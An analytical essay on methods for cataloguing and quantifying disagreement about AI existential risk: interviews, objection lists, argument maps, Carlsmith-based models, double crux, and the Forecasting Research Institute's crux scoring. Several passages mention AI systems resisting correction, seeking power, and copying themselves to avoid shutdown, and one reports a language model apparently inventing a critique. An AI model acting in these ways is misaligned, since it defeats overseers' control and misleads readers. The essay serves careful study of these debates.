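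Someone with this purpose may hear every objection as a misunderstanding. Trötzmüller suggested building a library of answers modelled on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts common arguments against climate change. A commenter called Marshall replied under Trötzmüller's post that educating sceptics makes sense in a mature field where experts agree, but that a young field without a consensus does better to engage with them, because they may be right.

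Trötzmüller could answer that his stated aim in the interviews was to understand people, not to convince them. He mostly used their own words, and when he summarised a long answer, he asked the speaker to approve the summary. Gates similarly warned against treating researchers as a crowd waiting to be converted, and reported learning about gaps in the argument from talking to them. Wanting to persuade people can even be a reason to listen carefully, because answering objections they don't hold won't persuade them.

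The records suggest that more information could resolve some of the disagreements but not others. Trötzmüller published objections that no introductory article would remove, such as the argument that small institutes can't get access to the models that matter. Gates's team advised people to treat the belief that AGI will never happen as a real difference in worldview, but to tell researchers who think somebody else is handling the problem how small and poorly funded the safety community is. That may well be the right response, because those researchers could simply have the facts wrong.

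But the purpose of the Gates interviews did affect the data, because Gates often didn't ask the firmest sceptics the question about working on alignment. In Field's survey, the purpose affected the interpretation, since he treated a gap in knowledge as a possible cause of scepticism but not of worry. In both cases, the criticism applies more to what the researchers left out or concluded than to the objections they recorded.

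It also matters whether the interviewer is open to being persuaded. Trötzmüller reported that only a few of the objections seemed convincing and that he had not meaningfully changed his position. McLean, who was trying to find out what safety researchers believed, changed his mind on one point. He had worried that research that generally improves people's understanding of AI would also speed up its development, but his respondents convinced him that such research was good on average. Trötzmüller was not necessarily closed-minded, since many of the arguments he heard were weak. One commenter suggested that he would have found better ones among people with more exposure to the subject.

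Trötzmüller suggested finding out which objections were misunderstandings by repeating the interviews in more depth, using the double crux technique and many more counterarguments to uncover each person's cruxes.

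## Classifying objections and mapping what depends on what

Interviews and surveys produce hundreds of reasons for disagreement, which are hard to use until someone sorts them. Some people have sorted them into lists, and others have mapped which conclusions depend on which disputed claims. Either way, the sorter decides which objections count as the same. A useful test is whether the same evidence would persuade everyone who raises them.

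### Lists of disagreements and objections

The *List of disagreements in AI safety* on Issa Rice's wiki covers disputes among people in the field. Its sections are the questions that Rice considers most relevant to decisions, such as when AGI will arrive, how likely AI is to end the world, and how fast AI will improve once it gets close to human level. Each question is broken down into smaller questions that together would answer it, and those are broken down in the same way. For example, under the question of when AGI will arrive is the question of how special human brains are among animal brains, because the more special they are, the longer it should take to build something equivalent. Under that is the question of whether language is the only special thing about humans.

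Rice also mentions the alternative of collecting only the innermost questions, or "cruxes", which Rice defines as the smallest set of questions whose answers would settle all the others. This differs slightly from the usual sense of a crux, a question whose answer would change a particular person's mind, because it concerns the structure of the debate. Someone's view may depend on an innermost question they have never thought about.

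A list of innermost questions would contain fewer repeats. Rice's page has three entries on whether intelligence has general principles that people can understand: under timelines, the probability of doom and MIRI's research. A reader of only one section wouldn't learn that the answer affects all three. But a funder can't do much with an opinion about chimpanzees unless someone has also written down what follows from it.

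The innermost questions may also be the hardest to settle. Rice complains that these discussions keep returning to the same few examples, such as humans versus chimps and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and that they often come down to differences in intuition. Rice also credits David Manheim with the point that some or most of the disagreements might just be confusion over definitions.

Most of the list is about AI risk in general, but one part covers specific lines of work, including "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's theoretical research into how to build AI systems that reason dependably. By Rice's account, Paul Christiano thinks this is fine to work on but that there isn't enough time for it, while other critics don't see how it would help anyone build an AGI. Christiano's objection would weaken if AGI turned out to be many decades away, but the other critics' objection would not.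 Rice is unsure whether MIRI's supporters expect more from the work than the critics do or have a lower standard for what counts as a useful insight.

Rice's other list, *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, has 13 entries, all about the case for working in the field rather than any particular agenda. People can reach the same conclusion from opposite premises. The "doomer" argument is that we are so likely to fail that there is no point in trying, and the "safety by default" argument is that things will go well without extra effort. A survey that recorded only whether people support AI safety work would count people who hold either view as opponents.

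Researchers have also classified scepticism in academic papers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by Roman Yampolskiy, gives a taxonomy of sceptics' reasons, citing sources that range from magazine articles to a piece by Voss called "AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, sorts objections by the kind of mistaken thinking behind them. This scheme could help someone who wants to correct mistakes, but it classes objections as mistaken before anyone has checked them and has no category for one that turns out to be right.

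Rice dislikes how the 2021 taxonomy is organised because many of its entries are very similar and most would fit under "safety by default". But Rice uses that heading very broadly, for people who think human-level AI is impossible, people who think alignment is easy, and people who say that AI takeover sounds like science fiction. Merging similar entries makes a list tidier, but it can hide what would change each person's mind. For example, a convincing demonstration of human-level AI would refute the first view but not the second.

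The yearly "shallow review" by Gavin Leech and colleagues starts with research agendas rather than their critics. Each entry in the latest edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), describes an agenda's work and theory of change, and links to recent outputs and, for some agendas, to standing critiques. Readers can look up one of those agendas and find the case against it. Rice's list of disagreements also allows this, but only for a few lines of work.

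The most useful field for a critic is often the theory of change. The entry on steering (changing a model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it) lists about a dozen assumptions, including that language models might scale to AGI, that models learn broadly human-like concepts, and that training a model towards what we want will also steer it away from what we don't want. A critic can reject one assumption and say exactly where the argument fails. The entry on pragmatic interpretability is harder to criticise in this way. It includes the claim that researchers can quickly build tools with measurable effects on real safety problems, but doesn't list what would have to be true for those tools to work on more capable systems.

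Leech and colleagues also index the agendas by the problems they could address, using a list by the researcher davidad. The index links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only six to the problem that an AI system with a goal has reasons to resist correction. This is only weak evidence that the field neglects the second problem, because one large agenda could involve more work than ten small ones.

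The review is broad because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they are not specialists in most of the areas. After the 2025 edition came out, someone from AE Studio, whose work the review covers, reported that one of the critiques listed against that work didn't seem to exist and that its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made it up. A fabricated critique is especially harmful in a record of disagreement because readers will assume that a real person holds the objection.

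### Sorting arguments by type of premise

Language models can also classify objections, if someone checks the results. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used them to classify the premises behind opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technologists and others. The September 2026 version of the paper covers 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

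First, two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third, GPT-4.1, compares the two summaries with the transcript and writes a final one. The same three models then break each summary into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the links between them. The models also add premises that the guest never stated but seems to have relied on. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one of these.

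Next, the models compare optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, even if the two guests never met. For existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions gave 9,182 pairs from different speakers, and the models classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory. For each contradictory pair, the models list the clashing claims and pick out the "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any of the others. These are similar to Rice's innermost questions, except that each root disagreement is between two particular people.

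The table shows the results for existential risk. The third column gives the share of root disagreements that would be of each type if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it. The figures for definitions are 100% minus the others.

| Type of premise | Example | Expected share | Actual share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
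| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks, much like a spam filter | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanently controlling a superintelligence amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.1% |

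The first five examples come from the comparison of Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Yampolskiy, who wrote the 2021 taxonomy. Both agree that extinction would be bad. The models found three root disagreements between them: whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about a risk that allows no second chance. Four other disagreements would disappear if they settled the question about gradual progress.

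Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides mostly disagree about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. This conclusion depends partly on separating forecasts from facts, which is reasonable because nobody can look up whether a forecast will come true. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* used four types of premise (definitional, factual, causal and moral), with no separate category for forecasts. If we count forecasts as facts in the new results, factual premises account for 44.7% of root disagreements, more than any other type, compared with an expected 49.3%.

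Definitions make up only about 4% of the roots, which is evidence against Manheim's suggestion that most disagreements are really confusion over terms. However, guests left nearly 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so those premises are the models' guesses.

The same problem affects values. A critic could say that people on podcasts rarely state their values, so an analysis of transcripts will miss conflicts over them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated values too, and that a months-long project in which opposing experts argued directly also found little moral conflict. The reply is fair, but the models fill the gaps by assuming the speaker is coherent. They may supply the value most people would hold, and could easily miss a guest who wouldn't mind if AI replaced humanity.

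Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains. They found nothing invented, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments faithfully, and an improvement on the Gates interviews, where the taggers' consistency is unknown. It is weaker evidence that the models can do the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict, because two faithful summaries can seem to conflict when the speakers had different systems in mind.

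Sorting objections by premise type shows what kind of evidence might help. Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, that research and critical tests can narrow those about causes, and that people will have to translate or negotiate when they differ over definitions or values. This is less reassuring for existential risk, because Yampolskiy argues that we may not get to learn from the decisive test. The study also measured disagreement about AI risk in general, so it can show that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about gradual progress, but not which research either of them would fund if he changed his mind.

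### From a diagram to a model

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram meant to connect disputed claims to research. Some boxes contain hypotheses phrased as questions, and others contain scenarios, problems or approaches to alignment. Arrows lead from a hypothesis to whatever a particular answer supports, and some are labelled "yes", "no" or "defer", with a short reason that the reader may reject. An arrow means that one claim is evidence for another or makes it more plausible, not that the first logically implies the second.

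One hypothesis, "ML scales to AGI?", is that the machine learning techniques of the time could reach human level without fundamental changes. People who accept it have a reason to study the safety of current systems, because what they learn should carry over to AGI. Those who aren't confident enough in it to commit to that work may prefer foundational or "deconfusion" research, which is meant to clarify basic concepts before anyone builds a solution on them.

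But Cottier and Shah point out that someone can answer yes and still choose foundational research, for example if they think that machine learning will produce AGI and that aligning it requires deep insights about intelligence. Two people working on the same agenda can therefore disagree about the hypothesis that seems to justify it. A critic who proved that machine learning will produce AGI would persuade one of them to leave but not the other.

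The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show how confident someone must be before switching agendas. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to add them. Cottier, Rice, Manheim and others expanded the diagram and rebuilt it in Analytica, a program for building decision models. The new map covered routes to human-level AI, how suddenly it might improve, whether training could produce systems with their own goals, what various safety agendas might achieve, and how things could go wrong.

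In this model, an arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change your probability for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects how likely it is to try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how fast it might improve, and so the probability of a catastrophe.

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The software would run the model many times, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity on every run, and count how often each outcome occurred. A user could assume faster hardware progress, run the model again, and see whether an alignment strategy still looked worthwhile. A completed model would have connected disagreement about AI risk in general to disagreement about research agendas.

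The team didn't get that far. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the 2021 series of posts that introduced the work, presented a preliminary version and asked readers for feedback as a form of expert input. The second stage, asking experts for probabilities, was still mostly a plan. The team first wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by the same words, so it designed an exercise in which they would sort cards with AI safety terms on them into groups and explain their choices. By then, the team had tried this only on itself. The 2022 report describes an initial implementation that can take probabilities.

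Members of the project later built a working model by starting with a much narrower argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses Joe Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The user enters six probabilities, including the probabilities that such systems will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that they will be much harder to build safely than unsafely. Each is conditional on the previous steps having happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of an existential catastrophe.

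The model also includes estimates from safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The median result was 9.15%, but the reviewers' answers varied so much that the team fitted a distribution to them. According to that distribution, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%. The distribution is useful because it shows disagreement that a single average would hide. But the model estimates only the overall probability of catastrophe, so it doesn't show which agenda would reduce that risk most.

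### A worked example with three nodes

A small example, using invented numbers and a path from Cottier and Shah's diagram, shows how a map could connect the two. They think how hard a catastrophic failure would be to foresee depends significantly on whether the first AGI is a goal-directed agent. If it would be hard to foresee, that favours research aiming for something close to mathematical proof of safety. Otherwise, watching for problems and correcting course may be enough.

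Suppose that Ruth and Omar agree on all of the following:

- If the first AGI is a goal-directed agent, there is an 80% chance that a failure would be hard to see coming. If it isn't, the chance is 10%.
- The proof agenda has a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe in either case.
- The correction agenda has a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe if the warning signs are visible, but only 5% if they are not.

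Ruth and Omar disagree only about whether the first AGI will be a goal-directed agent. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be, and Omar thinks the chance is 20%.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| First AGI is a goal-directed agent | 90% | 20% |
| Failure is hard to see coming | 73% | 24% |
| Proof agenda succeeds | 30% | 30% |
| Correction agenda succeeds | 20% | 47% |

For Ruth, the chance of a failure that is hard to see coming is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The correction agenda's chance of success is 0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.20, so she prefers the proof agenda. For Omar, the same calculations give a 0.24 chance of such a failure and a 0.47 chance that the correction agenda succeeds, so he prefers correction. Ruth and Omar agree completely about whether monitoring works, but an interviewer who asked only about agendas might think they disagree about it.

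Their disagreement is a double crux. If they learned that the first AGI would certainly be an agent, the correction agenda's chance would fall to 16% for both of them, and Omar would switch. If they learned that it certainly wouldn't be, Ruth would switch. The change happens when the probability of an agent is about 64%. Evidence that moved Ruth from 90% to 70% would be a large shift in her beliefs, but she would still fund the same research. (Conditional trees, which break a forecast into questions like this one, can help to find the questions that matter most.)

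People can also disagree about an arrow. Suppose Omar agreed with Ruth that there is a 90% chance of an agent, but thought that an agent's failure had only a 30% chance of being hard to see coming. He would then give the correction agenda a 45% chance of success and still prefer it. A survey that covered only the chance of an agent would miss this disagreement. People often disagree about both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that for catastrophic AI risks, both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters are contested.

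### Where maps go wrong

We can compare Ruth's and Omar's numbers only if Ruth and Omar mean the same thing by "goal-directed agent". Cottier and Shah define the node as whether the first AGI will be "most effectively modelled like a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent", and admit that nobody has formalised "goal-directed". If Ruth is thinking of any system that carries out long tasks and Omar of one that pursues a single aim without limit, they could give different numbers without disagreeing. Some people also think we should defer the question until we understand agency better, which the diagram can record but a model that requires a probability cannot.

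"ML scales to AGI?" is vague for a different reason. Cottier and Shah acknowledge that one could ask how much change in methods counts as a new paradigm. They were asking about the techniques of 2019, and developers have changed their methods a great deal since, so people could now agree on everything that has happened in AI and still disagree about whether the answer was yes.

A map can also leave out the claim that matters most to someone. One commenter noticed that Cottier and Shah's diagram had no node for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Shah's optimism rested largely on the belief that they will be, and many of the researchers Gates interviewed said something similar. Cottier agreed that this was a crux and that it would be good to expand the diagram in that direction.

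The diagram covers only technical approaches to alignment, so someone who would rather work on misuse or build up the field can't find their choice on it. It also has no node for how soon AGI will arrive. The commenter pointed out that a person who expects AGI very soon might work on current machine learning systems because foundational research would take too long, even if they thought it was better in principle. Someone who used the diagram to explain that person's choice would probably get the reason wrong.

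Anyone who maps a debate also decides which claims are open to dispute. Cottier and Shah left out several premises that they considered uncontroversial within the AI safety community, including the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. But one of the objections on Rice's list is that all sufficiently intelligent beings will converge on an objective morality, which contradicts that thesis. The diagram therefore works better for disagreements within the field than for disagreements with its critics. Carlsmith's argument had a similar problem even among people chosen to review it, and a few entries in the model are blank because reviewers were reluctant to accept his way of dividing up the question. Their disagreement may be deeper than that of someone who gave a very low number, but a blank entry can't affect the result.

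Finally, someone has to keep a map up to date. Cottier and Shah drew theirs in Google Drawings, which can't check whether the connections are consistent. A few months after it was published, a commenter asked Cottier about the arrow from agents to the scenario where humans are economically outcompeted, and Cottier wasn't certain why it was there. In October 2021, another commenter tried to rebuild the diagram in software designed for networks of beliefs and found more problems, such as a missing arrow from a world with many useful AI services to the strategy of correcting course, even though better tools should make that easier. The commenter asked whether there was a newer version to start from.

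Automation could reduce the work of upkeep. Language models can compile catalogues of objections and build the maps. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) describes a system that turns a written argument into a network of claims with probabilities attached. He reports that it extracted models as complex as Carlsmith's in minutes rather than the weeks it would take by hand, but he calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. Faster extraction won't clarify a vague claim in the original argument, and attaching a precise probability to that claim may make matters worse.

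Defenders of maps don't claim their maps are complete. Cottier described the diagram as a starting point and an example for later work, and said some connections were too weak to fit within its "clutter budget". *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that a good model lets people see the assumptions, change them and find out what follows. Such a model can also give some role to sceptics who distrust abstract arguments in general but can't identify a specific flaw, by letting users decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's reasoning compared with broader considerations.

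As evidence that models help people who disagree, the article describes a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the coast of Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. Once they had a model that made them discuss specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, which California then wrote into law. This is encouraging, but disagreements about the first AGI are harder because nobody can inspect it, whereas people can inspect an oil platform and estimate the cost of removing it.

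A better argument for maps is that they make specific criticism easier. Critics of Cottier and Shah's diagram could name a missing node or arrow, and Cottier could say whether he agreed. That exchange would have been much harder with an essay that left the same assumptions unstated.

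## Finding and measuring cruxes

A map of a debate shows which claims a conclusion depends on, but not which of them would change a particular person's mind. Finding that out requires asking the person, and in double crux, two people ask each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, has built a version in which groups look for cruxes and quantify them.

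### Double crux, step by step

The technique that Sabien described has five steps:

1. Two people find a claim that they disagree about, or that one of them holds much more confidently than the other.
2. They make the claim specific. They define its terms, choose a test case and, where they can, ask what to do instead of what to believe.
3. Each of them asks what would have to be true for them to change their mind. They compare their answers and look for one they share.
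4. They check the shared crux by imagining that it has turned out one way and then the other. If either of them would keep the same view regardless, they haven't found a double crux.
5. They start again with the crux as the new disagreement, and continue until they reach something that they can look up or test.

Suppose two people disagree about whether interpretability research deserves more money. In the second step, they might narrow the disagreement to a single grant for reverse-engineering a frontier model. The critic first says that sparse autoencoders lose information, but admits in the fourth step that she would refuse the grant even if they lost none. She objects because she doubts that a fuller explanation of the model would reveal a hidden goal any better than cheaper methods do. If the supporter would give up on the grant after learning she was right, they have a double crux and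 can start designing a test.

The two people may end the conversation there without writing anything down. Even if they keep notes, "this would change my mind" could mean their confidence would fall from 90% to 10% or only to 85%, and it leaves out how likely they are to get the answer that would change their mind. Nobody else can then tell whether their crux is better than another pair's, so FRI asked people for probabilities.

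### The tournament and the follow-up

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated various threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Their forecasts for the near future were often closer. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

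Some people blamed the tournament for the lack of agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

FRI tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to state their dispute and agree on what evidence would shift it. The project covered only AI risk. The full report came out in 2024, and a peer-reviewed article followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

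FRI picked 11 sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, favouring those who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

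Choosing people this way guarantees a wide gap, so the study can't show how AI experts in general are divided. The word "sceptic" can also mislead. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

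Participants and staff came up with roughly 250 candidate cruxes, most of them about events that might happen by 2030. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. FRI then rewrote the best ideas more carefully as four questions, and participants spent about an hour on each.

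For each candidate question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if it was. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

### How to score a crux

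An alarming event can be a poor crux if it is unlikely to happen. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents before 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so they don't expect to learn much by waiting to find out. FRI calls such events "red flags" and measures cruxes differently.

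That measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief. Let *p* be the person's probability of catastrophe today, *c* the chance that the answer is yes, *y* their probability of catastrophe after a yes, and *n* their probability after a no. FRI asked participants for the first three and calculated the fourth:

n = (p − c × y) / (1 − c)

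This makes the numbers cohere, because today's forecast has to equal the average of the two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. The score is then:

VOI = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

where D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) names as the measure for a companion study. It is how much worse someone would do, on average, by forecasting *p* when *q* was the right probability. Base-10 logarithms reproduce FRI's published scores.

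Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a yes on the crux at 20%. The participant would lower the risk estimate to 6.2% after a yes and raise it to 29.7% after a no. These estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.062 + 0.8 × 0.297 = 0.25. D is about 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. More than four-fifths of the VOI comes from the yes outcome, even though it has only a 20% chance.

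A score of 0.0127 is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would establish for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, a perfect question scores −(0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75), or 0.244. The crux in the example scores about 5.2% of that maximum, so learning the answer would remove about a twentieth of the person's uncertainty.

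The percentage matters most for the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even a perfect question scores only 0.0034. They also can't coherently think their estimate is likely to rise much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that they would later put the risk above 1%, their estimate today would have to be above 0.1%.

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them together. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between them. FRI measures the gap by asking what each person would gain in forecasting accuracy by switching to the other's view if the other were right. For forecasts *a* and *b*:

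Gap = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = gap today − [w × gap after a yes + (1 − w) × gap after a no]

The weight *w* combines the two people's estimates of how likely a yes is, using the geometric mean of their odds. A crux is "convergent" if its VOD is positive and "divergent" if it is negative. Dividing the VOD by the current gap between the two people gives it as a percentage of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues apply this to a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. The crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. (METR was then called ARC Evals.)

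| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The combined chance of a yes is about 22%. A yes would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, while a no would narrow it to about 19. The formula gives a VOD of 5.35% of the maximum, which is where FRI's headline finding that one of its best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap comes from. Rosenberg and colleagues also give an expected gap of 21.48 points, which they seem to have calculated by taking 5.35% off 22.7. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 21.7, so the expected narrowing is about one point.

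Yael, however, shouldn't expect the gap to narrow. Yael gives a yes a 31.5% chance, and at that weight the two possible gaps average 22.7 points, the same as today's gap. The expected narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate. In general, two people who agree on how likely a yes is can't expect their gap in percentage points to shrink, unless they might swap places as the more worried one. A strong convergent crux therefore needs people who disagree about the answer but agree about what would follow from it. Ruth and Omar did so in the three-node example, but Blake and Yael mostly disagreed about what would follow.

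### Eight weeks of argument

Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typo). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they were less worried because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so argument does not explain all of the concerned group's small shift.

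FRI had proposed four explanations for the original disagreement: people hadn't engaged with or understood each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or their worldviews differed on more than AI.

The evidence counts moderately against misunderstanding. In a final survey, each camp listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theory without real examples. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was technically difficult and that competition would make developers careless. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary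 noticed that the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' version. This omission is important because the sceptics had made the mirror-image argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

Different expectations for the years up to 2030 did not explain most of the gap either. The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each number is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person, and its numbers may not be consistent with each other.

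| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Concerned: % of maximum VOI | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: % of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
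| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0.00% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |
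| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 0.00% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |

Each camp's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. The median sceptic wouldn't have updated at all if the five alignment researchers, who included Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, had become less worried. This kind of crux is sensible, but it makes a poor entry in a record of disagreement because it leaves out what the evidence would be, and if everyone gave it, they would all be waiting for each other to change their minds.

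Apart from this, Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two groups' top cruxes. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics mostly wanted to know about deadly technology and real examples of AI seeking power. The lack of overlap partly depends on ranking the questions by raw VOI, which puts the evaluators' question eighth for the sceptics among those that resolve by 2030. When questions are ranked by VOI as a percentage of the maximum, it comes second for the sceptics and is also among the best for the concerned group, so it is the nearest thing to a double crux in the study. If we combine its quick and careful versions, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while no other question was the best for more than seven.

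Most of the expected convergence between the concerned participants and the sceptics comes from the possibility that nobody finds these abilities. If years passed without such a finding, the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if someone did find them, but gave that only a 1% chance. The concerned participants also disagreed about what finding them would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it.

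The question about the five alignment researchers would push people further apart. One concerned participant, whom FRI calls Riley, put the risk at 30%. Riley would lower that estimate to 15% if the researchers became much less worried, and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change that estimate either way. Since Claire thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds, the most probable outcome on the pair's combined odds is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire's estimate stays the same.

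Several popular topics had no value as cruxes to the median person in either camp: whether AI boosts US growth, whether governments require tests before release, and whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue. Some questions may have failed because of their wording. Both camps thought instrumental convergence mattered, but neither would update on four peer-reviewed examples of it. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended so much on who was judging that it was "essentially meaningless". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong was confused by some of the criteria, and thought one of them would be much harder for a frontier model to meet than the others.

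The two camps disagreed less about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. However, the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the original dispute may therefore be about when things go wrong. But FRI lengthened the period and widened the list of outcomes at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the smaller gap.

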